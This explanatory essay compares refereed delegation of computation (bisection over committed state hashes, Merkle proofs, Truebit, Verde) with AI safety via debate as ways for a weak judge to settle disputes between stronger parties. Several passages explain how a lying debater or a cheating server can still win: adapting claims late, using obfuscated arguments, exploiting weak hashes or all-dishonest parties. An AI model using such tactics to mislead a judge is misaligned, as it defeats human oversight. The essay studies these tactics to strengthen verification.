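# Committed execution traces in computation disputes, and why natural-language debate lacks an equivalent

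## Two ways to settle a dispute before a weak judge

Refereed delegation and AI safety via debate both let a weak judge settle a dispute between stronger parties. In refereed delegation, a client that lacks the computing power to run a program gives it to two or more servers. If the servers return different answers, the client questions them until it can tell which one made an error. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue before a person who could not have worked out the answer alone, and who then picks the winner. Refereed delegation comes from cryptography and complexity theory, and several blockchain projects run versions of it. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on work that people cannot check directly.

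*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a fictitious energy market in which 100 households have meters that record their electricity use minute by minute, and a program calculates what each household owes for the day. One run takes 10,248,000,888 instructions. The electricity provider posts its result to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each of these computers repeats all the work, so long computations there are far too expensive. Any household can run the program itself and dispute the result. The blockchain must then determine which result is correct while doing only a tiny part of the computation. Nehab and Teixeira also built machines that cheat. One kind altered a household's readings just after the program had checked the signature on them, which changed what every household owed.

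The weak party is the referee in a dispute over a computation and the judge in a debate. The judge is usually a human. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes an expert who must judge a large pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) without reading all of it. One AI system wrote the change, another looks for flaws in it, and the expert rules on their exchange.

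The guarantees rest on different assumptions. Refereed delegation needs at least one honest server, meaning one that follows the protocol. *Specular* (2022), which presents a blockchain design, explains that the client immediately accepts any result both servers return. The client will therefore accept a false result if both servers agree on it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, did not assume an honest debater. They made debate a zero-sum game, in which one side wins what the other loses, and their hopes for it depended on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

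### States and execution traces

A running program's state at any moment is the contents of the machine's memory and drives, and of the registers that hold the numbers the processor is working on. Each instruction turns one state into the next. Nehab and Teixeira write this as S(i+1) = STEP(S(i)), and the program has finished once STEP leaves the state unchanged. The sequence of states from input to output is the program's execution trace.

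Take a program that starts from 3 and adds 5, 2 and 7, one after another. Its state consists of the running total and the numbers still to come, so its trace has four states:

- total 3, with 5, 2 and 7 to come
- total 8, with 2 and 7 to come
- total 10, with 7 to come
- total 17, with nothing to come

Anyone who has one of these states can work out the next without knowing how the program got there, so a referee can check a single step without checking the others.

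All this assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. Two honest servers that run such a program on the same input produce identical traces, so if two traces differ, at least one server did not follow the program. Ordinary software is not always deterministic. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to training machine-learning models, uses a special software library, RepOps, to make the computation deterministic.

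Researchers record traces in several forms. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) uses a table with the input and starting configuration in the first row and the answer in the last non-blank row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep only the one bit that the machine writes at each step, and call this a transcript. A trace of complete states for ten billion steps on a machine with a million words of memory would fill 10^16 words. A client too weak to run the program could not receive or read that much.

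### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The servers send short hashes in place of states. A hash function H turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share a hash. Two such inputs form a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with any feasible amount of computing.

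Suppose that a server sends the client H(v), the hash of some value v, and reveals v itself later. The client hashes what it receives and compares. A server that tries to pass off another value will fail the comparison unless it has found a collision. The hash thus serves as a commitment: a short message that fixes a value, so that its sender cannot later present a different value as the one fixed. The name for this property is binding. (Many commitment schemes also keep the value secret until the sender reveals it. A bare hash does not do that for a value which others can guess, and refereed delegation has no need of it.)

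A commitment can bind a server to a wrong answer. If the server commits to a total of 18 when the right total is 17, the commitment only prevents it from later passing off 17 as the total it committed to.

For a large body of data a single hash is awkward, because a server that wants to prove one word of it would have to send the whole. A Merkle tree removes the difficulty. Take four items, a, b, c and d, and hash each one. Join the hashes of a and b end to end and hash the result, which gives P. Do the same with the hashes of c and d, which gives Q. Then join P and Q and hash once more. With ‖ for joining:

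P = H(H(a) ‖ H(b))

Q = H(H(c) ‖ H(d))

R = H(P ‖ Q)

R is the Merkle root, and it commits whoever sends it to all four items at once.

Suppose that a client holds only R, and a server wants to show that the third item is c. The server sends c together with two hashes, H(d) and P. The client hashes c, joins the result to H(d) and hashes again, which should give Q. It then joins P to Q, hashes, and checks that the result equals R. The client never sees a, b or d. To pass off a false item, the server would need a hash collision. The proof also establishes the item's position, because only the third place in the tree has H(c) joined on the left of H(d) and Q on the right of P.

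A proof takes one hash for each level of the tree, so it needs two hashes for four items, 20 for about a million and 30 for about a billion. When the items are the words in a machine's memory at one step, the root is called a state hash, a short string that commits to the entire state. The items can also be the rows of a whole trace, as in *Outsourcing Computation*. If a, b, c and d are the four states of the adding program, R commits a server to everything the program did. With such commitments, the referee can use repeated halving to find the first step on which two servers disagree, and then run that step itself.

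### Recursive debate

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The judge's verdict serves as the reward in training.

A good argument may be far longer than the judge can sit through. Irving and colleagues proposed stating the conclusion of the argument's first half and then choosing which half to discuss. Repeating this step gives recursive debate. One debater, Alice, makes a claim and offers subclaims that would together establish it. Her opponent, Bob, picks a subclaim that he thinks is false. Alice must then split that one, and they continue until the judge can decide what is left. Bob has no false subclaim to pick if all of them are true, but if the original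 claim is false and the subclaims really would establish it, at least one of them must be false, so he always has one to pick.

Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She must say how many are in each half of the range. She correctly gives four below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks that half, and Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob picks the false claim, and she says there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks the last pair, and she says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. The judge, who until now has only had to check her addition, divides 15 by 3 and sees that she is wrong. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two figures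 must add up to her total at every split, so at least one of them would always have been wrong.

About n such rounds are enough for the numbers up to 2^n, although there are 2^n of them to count. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick (polynomial-time) checks can decide every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered the result as an analogy for what human judges might manage and did not expect real systems to reach it.

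Irving and colleagues applied the same halving to the simulation of a process over many steps. Alice gives the state at the end and the state halfway, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This is very close to refereed delegation without the hashes, and it is also restricted to deterministic steps. They pointed out that if each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is wildly improbable.

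Arguments about real work do not split so neatly. In the pull-request example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coding AI defends the value by going through the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The expert can look up the version and rule without reading more than a little of the code. If every claim splits into three subclaims and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the complete argument ends in 59,049 separate claims, but the judge hears only about three per level.

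### Where the two methods began

Complexity theorists studied weak verifiers and competing provers before either method had its present name. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with introducing the model. An efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that one-round protocols of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that protocols with a polynomial number of rounds can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

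Someone renting servers needs a protocol that does not require provers with unlimited power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave one in which the honest server's work stays practical. It covers any efficiently computable function and needs only a collision-resistant hash function, and its number of rounds grows logarithmically with the computation's length. They built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and tested it on live cloud servers. The later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), added a one-round protocol that covers a narrower class of computations and does not depend on hashing for its security. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) report in *Refereed Learning* that one of the protocols has since gone into commercial use among competing agents with money at stake.

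Irving and colleagues introduced debate in 2018, having come upon it while trying to understand amplification, a scheme in which a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones for an AI system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work on debate, cite the 2013 article as "a similar model with competing provers". In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, one of the inventors of refereed delegation, and his co-authors call debate related but "very different" in its methods and specific goals. Both descriptions seem fair. The parties are arranged in much the same way, but the known delegation protocols handle fully specified deterministic computations on inputs that the referee can read in full, whereas an argument in words has no STEP function and no agreed list of states to hash.

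Still, a small experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that fixing something in advance can help in a debate too. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name the false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could settle on any wrong digit as the game went on. With four pixels, the honest player's win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. The liar gained a good deal from being free to adapt, though the players were search programs and the task was a toy.

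That liar committed to a conclusion but not to any intermediate steps. The coding AI in the pull-request debate can likewise wait until it hears that the library call is under attack before deciding to rely on the documentation. A server that has committed to its whole trace cannot choose its steps after hearing the challenge. But a party bound to all its claims can still win with a false one if the other side cannot locate the error. Debate researchers have encountered this problem in obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed but in which neither can feasibly find the flaw. How, then, does a committed trace help the honest side, and can a natural-language debate provide the same help?

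## How a dispute over a long computation is narrowed to one step

Two servers run the same program on the same input and report different outputs. Because they start in the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a step that both enter in the same state and leave in different states. Bisection finds such a step. The referee asks both servers for the hash of their state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If the hashes match, the search continues in the second half, and if they differ, it continues in the first. When one step is left, the referee runs it. Canetti and colleagues built refereed delegation on this search. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) report in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that they later arrived at it independently. Their system, Truebit, lets people dispute the answers to computing tasks on the Ethereum blockchain.

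### An eight-step example

An example program has a single number, x, as its state. Each step replaces x with 2x + 1 modulo 101. The program starts at 3 and runs for 8 steps. One server follows the rule throughout. The other makes one error, writing 54 instead of 53 at step 6, and then follows the rule from 54.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
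| Honest server | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 26 | 53 | 6 | 13 |
| Cheat | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 26 | 54 | 8 | 17 |

The referee receives two outputs, 13 and 17. Suppose that it is too weak to run all eight steps itself. (With states this small the servers can send the numbers themselves. With large states they would send hashes, and the search would go the same way.)

1. The disputed stretch runs from step 0 to step 8, so the referee asks about step 4. Both servers report 63. The error must lie in the second half.
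2. The stretch now runs from step 4 to step 8, and its midpoint is step 6. The honest server reports 53 and the cheat 54, so the referee keeps the half from step 4 to step 6.
3. The midpoint is step 5, where both report 26. Only the step from 5 to 6 remains.

The referee doubles 26, adds one and gets 53. The honest server reported 53 for step 6, so the referee accepts that server's final output, 13. The referee has executed only one of the eight steps. It does not need to check that 26 is the right number at step 5, because both servers reported 26 and one of them is honest.

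### The invariant and its proof

The search works because of an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round preserves. Let l and r be the left and right ends of the disputed stretch, and let A(i) and B(i) be the hashes that the two servers report for step i. The invariant is

A(l) = B(l) and A(r) ≠ B(r), with l < r.

At the start, l is 0 and r is t, the total number of steps. The servers agree at step 0 because the input fixes that state. They disagree at step t because otherwise there would be no dispute.

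Suppose the invariant holds and more than one step separates l from r. The referee picks a step m between them and compares A(m) with B(m). If A(m) and B(m) are equal, m becomes the new left end, and the servers still disagree at the right end. If A(m) and B(m) differ, m becomes the new right end, and the servers still agree at the left end. Either way, the invariant holds on a shorter stretch. Since the stretch shrinks every round, the search must reach r = l + 1.

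At that point both servers report the same state at step l and different states at step l + 1. The honest server's state at step l is correct, so the cheat's is too. The rule gives exactly one next state, which is the one the honest server reported. The referee computes it and sees that the cheat's report is wrong.

This proof holds whether or not the cheat's reports are consistent with each other. Suppose that the cheat tries to remove the error from the second half. It can run the rule backwards from 17, which gives 8, 54, 77 and then 38. So it reports 38 at step 4, and every step in the second half now follows the rule. But the honest server reports 63 at step 4, so the referee turns to the first half. Working backwards again, the cheat has to report 34 at step 2, where the honest server has 15, and 67 at step 1, where the honest server has 7. The one remaining step leads from 3 to 67,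 and the referee computes 7. A true trace that ends in 17 starts from 33, and the referee knows that the input was 3. The cheat could choose its states during the dispute because the servers did not have to fix each state until the referee asked for it. Some protocols make the servers fix the whole trace first, but bisection catches this cheat in either case.

Bisection may find a later divergence between the servers' traces instead of the first, because two traces can diverge, agree again and then diverge once more. One wrong step is enough to settle the dispute. A referee that wants the first divergence can compare whole histories, since two histories that differ at some point also differ in every longer version. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) does this for computations over large public logs such as the Bitcoin blockchain. In its example, one server's history is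 abcde and another's is abxyz. The client compares the first two entries, which match, then the first four, which do not, then the first three, which also do not. The histories therefore diverge at the third entry.

### How the referee checks the last step

In a realistic dispute, the state before the last step may be gigabytes of memory, and the referee holds only its hash. But a single instruction reads and writes just a few words. Nehab and Teixeira have one of the servers send the referee an access log, which lists those reads and writes in order. Each entry gives the type of access, the address, the word stored there before the access, and the sibling hashes that prove the word was there.

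Put the example program on a machine with four words of memory. The words are a, b, the program's number, and d. Before the disputed step the number is 26, and both servers have reported the state hash

N = H(P ‖ H(H(26) ‖ H(d))), where P again combines the hashes of a and b.

The log's first entry is a read of the third word, with the value 26 and the hashes H(d) and P. The referee computes the root from these and checks that it equals N. It now knows that the memory held 26 at that address, so it applies the rule and gets 53. The second entry is a write to the same word. The referee checks the old value in the same way and then repeats the calculation with 53 in place of 26:

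N′ = H(P ‖ H(H(53) ‖ H(d))).

The new root is the hash of the entire memory after the step. The other words in memory have not changed, so the hashes that proved the old number can also be used to compute the new root. The cheat's hash for step 6 does not match because it was computed from a memory with 54 in that position.

The server that supplies the log has little room to cheat, because the referee computes the result itself and follows the machine's own logic to check that each entry has the expected address. In Nehab and Teixeira's protocol, the referee asks only one server for a log. If the log leads from the agreed hash to the hash that this server claimed, the server wins. Otherwise its opponent does. When Nehab and Teixeira tested the check on a 248-step program, the one honest party beat all 279 dishonest machines. These machines tampered with the memory, a register or the instruction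 itself at various moments, and they could also forge access logs.

The last step can be a processor instruction, a Turing machine step or a ledger update, depending on the protocol. Truebit's designers describe their protocol for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes a tape one square at a time. The party defending its answer proves the machine's internal state, the position of its head and the contents of three neighbouring squares before and after the step. In *Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* (2022), a verifier checks a single ledger update, such as the change one transaction makes to account balances.

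Van den Hooff and colleagues record a computation as a history of function calls and returns. In their example program, F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. Suppose two servers running F(5) agree on the first four entries of the history: the calls F(5), G(5) and H(10), and the return of 11 from H(10). To find the right fifth entry, the client looks for the innermost call that has not returned, which is G(5). It runs G itself, using the recorded 11 instead of computing H(10) again, and gets 22. So the fifth entry must be the return of 22 from G(5), and a server that recorded something else is wrong.

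### The cost of a dispute

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over t steps takes about log₂ t rounds. The 8-step example took three rounds. Nehab and Teixeira's energy-market program, with ten billion instructions, would take 34 rounds of simple halving. A trillion steps would take 40, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Making a computation a thousand times as long adds only ten rounds, and the referee still executes a single step.

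The amount of data is also small. With 256-bit (32-byte) hashes, the two servers send a total of 2,560 bytes over 40 rounds. If the machine has about a million words of memory, each access in the final log needs 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes. A step with three accesses would bring the total to around 4,500 bytes, plus the few words themselves. Nehab and Teixeira give the referee's effort as O(k log t + k log s), where k is the size of a hash and s is the number of words in memory. The first term is for the search and the second is for the final check.

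The servers have more to do, because they must find their state at each midpoint. Each server keeps a copy of its state at the left end of the stretch and runs forward from there, since starting over from the input could take up to a whole run per round. It runs half of the program in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, which adds up to less than one full run. It must also hash its memory once per round. The total is O(t + ks log t), again in Nehab and Teixeira's notation. The servers do this work only if they disagree on the output.

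Waiting for replies can slow a dispute more than sending data does. In every round the referee needs a reply before it can ask the next question, and on a blockchain every reply is a separate transaction. In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity*, Agrawal, Neu and colleagues (2022) built a bisection protocol that lets an Ethereum wallet catch up with the chain without downloading its history. They found that the protocol sent so little data that the back-and-forth became the practical bottleneck.

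### Revealing several states per round

Truebit reduces the number of rounds by having the Solver, the party defending an answer, reveal more in each. The Solver posts the Merkle root of its state at c equally spaced steps across the disputed stretch of t steps, at t/c, 2t/c and so on up to t. The Challenger replies with i, the position of the first root that differs from its own. The next round covers only the stretch between root i − 1, which the Challenger accepts, and root i, which it rejects. The invariant is the same as before, but each round divides the stretch by c instead of by 2, so the search takes log t / log c rounds. If the Solver in the 8-step example were the cheat and c were 8, it would post the roots of all eight states at once, and the Challenger would answer "6".

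A false challenge also fails. Each of an honest Solver's states follows from the one before it, so whichever stretch the Challenger picks, the search ends on a step that the referee finds correct.

Fewer rounds mean more data in total. For 2⁴⁰ steps and 32-byte hashes, the figures are:

| States revealed per round (c) | Rounds | Hashes posted | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 2,560 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 5,120 |
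| 32 | 8 | 256 | 8,192 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4,096 | 131,072 |

Increasing the number of states from 2 to 16 saves 30 rounds and adds a few thousand bytes of data, while increasing it from 32 to 1,024 saves only 4 rounds and multiplies the data by 16. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that the returns diminish as the data in a round approaches what one Ethereum block can hold.

*Verde* departs from halving for a different reason. When the computation is the training of a neural network, a state consists of all the network's parameters and the optimizer's records, so hashing it is slow. For a language model with eight billion parameters, it took about 15 seconds on the processor tested. The servers therefore save their state at fewer than 100 checkpoints and send the referee all the hashes in one message. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ, and the servers rerun only the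 segment leading up to it, with checkpoints closer together. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model of that size. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1% but store a few terabytes.

### Four assumptions and what happens without them

The proof uses four assumptions:

- The step rule is deterministic.
- The hash function is collision-resistant.
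- At least one party is honest and has run the computation.
- The referee can carry out one step correctly.

If the computation isn't deterministic, the search still ends on a step that both servers start in the same state and finish in different states, but both may be right. This happens with neural networks. Computers round fractional numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors add the same numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can disagree, and a referee that repeats the sum in one order will rule against one of them.

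RepOps, the library behind Verde, solves this by forcing the same order on all hardware. With it, large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer, and running or training a small Llama language model took about 60% longer. According to *Specular*, two blockchain systems, Arbitrum Nitro and Optimism, avoid the issue by removing this kind of arithmetic from the instruction sets that their referees check.

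*TAO* (2025) allows results to differ within a tolerance, set separately for each type of operation in the network. Once the dispute is narrowed to one operation, the referee checks whether the discrepancy is within the theoretical limit for rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes based on errors measured in practice. This makes disputes possible on ordinary hardware, but the test is weaker than exact equality. A server that keeps its alterations within the tolerance at every operation will pass, so the protection depends on how tight the thresholds are.

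Agrawal and colleagues describe a case where bisection fails to settle a dispute even though no rounding is involved. Their protocol works for Ethereum because each period has one committee of validators, who sign over their role to the next committee. It does not work for proof-of-work chains such as Bitcoin, where a block may have several valid successors. An attacker can secretly build a branch from the middle of the honest chain. Bisection finds the block where the two chains diverge, but the verifier then has two valid blocks and no grounds for choosing between them.

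Collision resistance matters because the referee compares hashes and never sees the complete states. Suppose the 8-step example used a weak hash, the last digit of the number. The cheat wants the output 51, which the rule produces from 12 in two steps. It gives the honest hashes up to step 5 and the last digit of 12 at step 6, so the search again ends on the step from 5 to 6, with 6 as the agreed hash for step 5. When the referee asks for the number behind that hash, the cheat sends 56 instead of 26, since both end in 6. The referee computes 2 × 56 + 1 = 113, which the rule reduces to 12. This matches the cheat's claim for step 6, so the cheat wins with a false output.

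Agrawal and colleagues proved that a sound hash function makes this kind of escape practically impossible. In their version, both provers fix a whole list in a Merkle tree before the search begins. The search ends at a position j where the two lists differ, and it could go wrong only if the entries at j − 1 also differed. But those entries lie under a tree node whose hash both provers agreed on. If they differed, the cheating prover would have broken the hash function by showing two different entries under one hash. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that for a fixed hash length, even accidental collisions become likely once a computation is long enough. They suggest using longer hashes or having the referee check more than one step at the end. Posting complete states would remove the risk but would require posting much more data.

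The third assumption fails if every party is dishonest. Suppose the cheat with the output 17 faces another cheat, which writes 16 instead of 15 at step 2 and ends at 77. They disagree at step 4 (63 against 67) and at step 2 (15 against 16), but agree on 7 at step 1. The referee computes 15 from 7, rejects 77 and accepts 17, without ever checking step 6, where the first cheat made its error. Verde has the same limit with any number of servers. If all of them are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining server's false output.

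An honest party must have run the computation itself. A server that only suspects that 17 is wrong cannot say what the number at step 4 should be, so it cannot direct the search towards the error. Debaters can have the same problem when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. An honest party also has to stay available. Under Truebit's rules, a party that misses a deadline loses, and *Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* requires the party defending its claim to answer each query within one round. Without such a rule, a cheat could avoid defeat by not responding.

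Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to count on even one honest and diligent volunteer in a large public network, so Truebit pays people to check. About once in a thousand tasks, it makes the Solver submit a wrong answer on purpose. Whoever checks the task and reports the error wins a large jackpot. Checkers cannot tell in advance which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check them all. Teutsch and Reitwießner remark that if a task is so long that a dispute over it would outlast a human life, potential challengers may not bother despite the money.

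Finally, each step must be small enough for the referee to carry out. A single training step of a large neural network is too big, because it can require the referee to download many gigabytes and use even more memory than that. Verde therefore runs a second search within the disputed training step. The servers list hashes for each operation in the step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation where their hashes differ. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

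The referee also needs the correct rule. If its copy of the example's rule added two instead of one, it would compute 54 from 26 and decide for the cheat. *Specular* argues that several blockchain systems run a similar risk. Their referees check the instructions of one particular compiled program rather than the system's published specification, so if that program contains a bug, the referee enforces the bug. Specular's own referee checks the instructions that the Ethereum specification defines. Servers can then run independently written software, and a server whose software follows the specification can win against one whose software has the bug.

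## Which values must be fixed before the search begins

A referee can bind the servers to only their final answers, to each intermediate state when the search reaches it, or to the whole trace before the search starts. These designs are easy to confuse because a Merkle root may commit a server either to the machine's memory at a single step or to every step of the run.

A referee that has only the servers' final answers could accept the majority's answer or run the program itself. *Verde* points out that accepting the majority's answer is safe only if most of the servers are honest. Nehab and Teixeira cite the blockchain system Optimism, as it worked in 2021, as an example of running the program again. When someone challenged a result, the blockchain repeated the entire computation, so the system could check only programs that the blockchain itself was able to run.

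To search for the error instead, the referee must ask for intermediate states and hold the servers to their replies. If the servers could change their replies, a cheat could make the referee go back through the computation one step at a time. In the 8-step example, the search against the cheat with the output 17 ends on the step from 5 to 6, where both servers have reported 26 for step 5. The cheat could then change its 26 to 77, which the rule does turn into 54, its number for step 6. The servers would now disagree about step 5, so the referee would have to check the step from 4 to 5, and there the cheat could change its 63 to 38, which leads to 77. It could keep doing this all the way back to the input. If the cheat can't change the 26 after sending it, the dispute ends at the step from 5 to 6.

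The published protocols bind the parties as follows:

| Protocol | Before the search | During the search |
|---|---|---|
| Original two-party protocol, as *Specular* and Nehab and Teixeira describe it | Each server's final result | Each server's state hash at the step requested |
| Truebit (Teutsch and Reitwießner) | The Solver's answer | The Solver's state hashes, several per round |
| *Verde* | Hash of each server's final checkpoint | Hashes of earlier checkpoints, then of single operations |
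| *Outsourcing Computation* | Answer, running time and Merkle root of the whole table of states | Hashes and data under that root |
| Tournaments (Nehab and Teixeira) | Merkle root over the state hashes of the run | Hashes under that root, with further roots for long programs |

The first three protocols require commitments on request, and the last two require a commitment to the trace at the start. In Truebit, both parties privately run the whole computation before the game begins, but only the Solver commits to states.

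*Verde* must stop a server from retracting its earlier claim when the search moves from training steps to the operations inside one step. Otherwise, a server that had reported a false checkpoint could send the correct list of operations, and the referee would find no difference between the two servers' lists. *Verde* therefore defines a checkpoint's hash as the Merkle root over all the operations in the training step that produced it. The referee checks that each server's list matches the root that server sent earlier, then finds the first entry that differs. If the servers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof of where it came from. The referee runs the operation only if the servers report different outputs from the same inputs.

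### Choosing midpoints late

With two parties, one of them honest, a cheat gains nothing by choosing its midpoints during the search. In the 8-step example, the honest server's numbers up to step 4 are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. The cheat has claimed 17 and planned nothing else. When the referee asks about step 4, it makes up 64. The honest server reports 63, so the search turns to the first four steps, and the referee asks about step 2. The cheat can say whatever it likes:

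| Cheat's number at step 2 | Next question | Cheat's reply | Step the referee runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Step 3 | 31 | 3 to 4 | 63, but the cheat said 64 |
| 15 | Step 3 | Anything else | 2 to 3 | 31, but the cheat said something else |
| Anything else | Step 1 | 7 | 1 to 2 | 15, but the cheat said something else |
| Anything else | Step 1 | Anything else | 0 to 1 | 7, but the cheat said something else |

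In every row the referee starts from a number that both servers reported and computes the honest server's next number. The cheat has only chosen which of the four steps will expose it. Planning ahead would not have helped, since the input is fixed. (From 64 the rule would lead to 29 at step 8, not 17. The cheat has made a second error in the other half, but the referee never needs to look there.)

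Hearing the honest server's reply first doesn't help the cheat either. If it copies the reply, the servers agree at that step, and the search moves to the steps after it, where the cheat still has to reach 17. *Specular* calls the protocol "full-information", meaning that no party has to keep its state private. Nehab and Teixeira say collision-resistant hashing removes the need for the private channels in Feige and Kilian's protocol.

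Late commitments can be plain numbers instead of hashes. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues use this kind of search to add up a function's values at 2^d points, far too many for the verifier to add itself. The search is a more general form of the prime-counting debate. After d rounds, the verifier looks up the value at the one remaining point. The provers then swap roles, so the verifier looks up two values in total. The sums are short enough to send openly, and the verifier only has to remember them. As in the prime-counting debate, a false total forces the prover to give a false sum at every split, whether or not it planned its figures in advance.

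### Disputes that need no search

Canetti and colleagues also have a protocol in which the verifier settles the first disagreement directly. The verifier wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate when the truth is expensive to find out. In their example, a researcher compares models that predict how proteins interact. To check a prediction, the researcher often has to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope.

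The researcher can put each question to two provers who know the answers. When they agree, the answer is right, because one of them is honest. The first time they differ, the researcher runs an experiment on that question, which serves as the trusted oracle. The result shows which prover lied, and the researcher takes every later answer from the other. If the provers agree on the first 36 of 100 proteins and differ on the 37th, the researcher needs only one experiment for all 100.

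Nobody has to commit to anything in advance, because each question is already small enough for the oracle to decide. A question about the output of ten billion instructions is too large for the oracle, so a dispute over it needs intermediate states and a search. The proof also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If the experiment were noisy, a single chance error could make the honest prover lose.

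Only the verifier saves work. Picking a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any small ε, may require the provers to search exponentially many inputs for the few on which the models differ. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this search if the provers can only query the models.

### Spot checks of a single prover

A cheating server gains nothing by choosing its midpoint values after the search begins, because the honest server supplies the correct value each time. A verifier with only one prover has no other replies to compare with that prover's, so it must decide for itself which parts of the computation to check.

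Suppose a lone prover claims 17 in the 8-step example, and the verifier picks one step at random and asks for the numbers before and after it. A prover that has committed only to the output can pass every such check. For any of the first seven steps, it gives the true numbers. For the last step, it gives 8 and 17, which also follow the rule. The true number after step 7 is 6, but the verifier would notice the discrepancy only by asking about both step 7 and step 8, and a prover that sees both questions before answering can move the discrepancy to another step.

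Now suppose the prover must first send the Merkle root of its whole trace and prove that each answer belongs to it. Every trace from 3 to 17 has at least one wrong step, and the prover must decide where to put it before hearing the question. One random check finds a wrong step with probability at least 1/8, and 20 independent checks find one about 93% of the time.

This is still not enough for a long program. If one of the energy-market program's ten billion steps were wrong, the prover would be bound to that error, but a million random checks would find it only about once in 10,000 attempts. In refereed delegation, the honest server directs the search to the error, so a lone verifier needs another way to find it.

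A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a long and highly redundant way of writing a proof, in which a false claim causes errors in so many places that a few random checks will probably hit one. *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) describes how Joe Kilian combined PCPs with Merkle trees in 1992. The prover writes out the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root. The verifier requests positions only after receiving the root, and the prover reveals them with their Merkle proofs. The exchange takes four messages, and the verifier's work grows with a power of the logarithm of the time a direct check would take.

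Other researchers later tried to replace the Merkle root with encryption. The verifier would encrypt its questions, and the prover would answer without being able to read them. Bitansky and colleagues recount the objection that a cheating prover could still "zigzag", answering different questions from different versions of the proof. A later proposal restored the Merkle root, but proving it secure required stronger assumptions about the hash function than collision resistance.

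How the verifier chooses what to check also matters. In Proof-of-Learning, a method for checking a single party that trains a neural network, the trainer shares saved checkpoints, and the verifier repeats the stretches of training in which the network's parameters changed most. According to *Verde*, researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods. A trainer that knows how the verifier chooses has a reason to keep its false changes small.

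### Contests that anyone can join

On a public blockchain, one person can enter a dispute under hundreds of false names (a Sybil attack). The original protocol for many parties may eliminate only one party per search, so an honest party could face hundreds of searches in a row. A knockout tournament would be much faster, taking nine rounds for 301 parties, but Nehab and Teixeira found that the obvious version fails because someone can deliberately defend a correct answer badly.

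Suppose an honest server and a saboteur both claim 13, a cheat claims 17, and the saboteur's first match is against the cheat. When the referee asks about step 4, the saboteur lies and says 64, while the cheat says 63. Because they disagree, the search turns to the first half and ends on an error by the saboteur, so 17 beats 13. In a two-party dispute this lie would hurt only the party that tells it, but here it can eliminate the correct answer because neither player in the match is honest.

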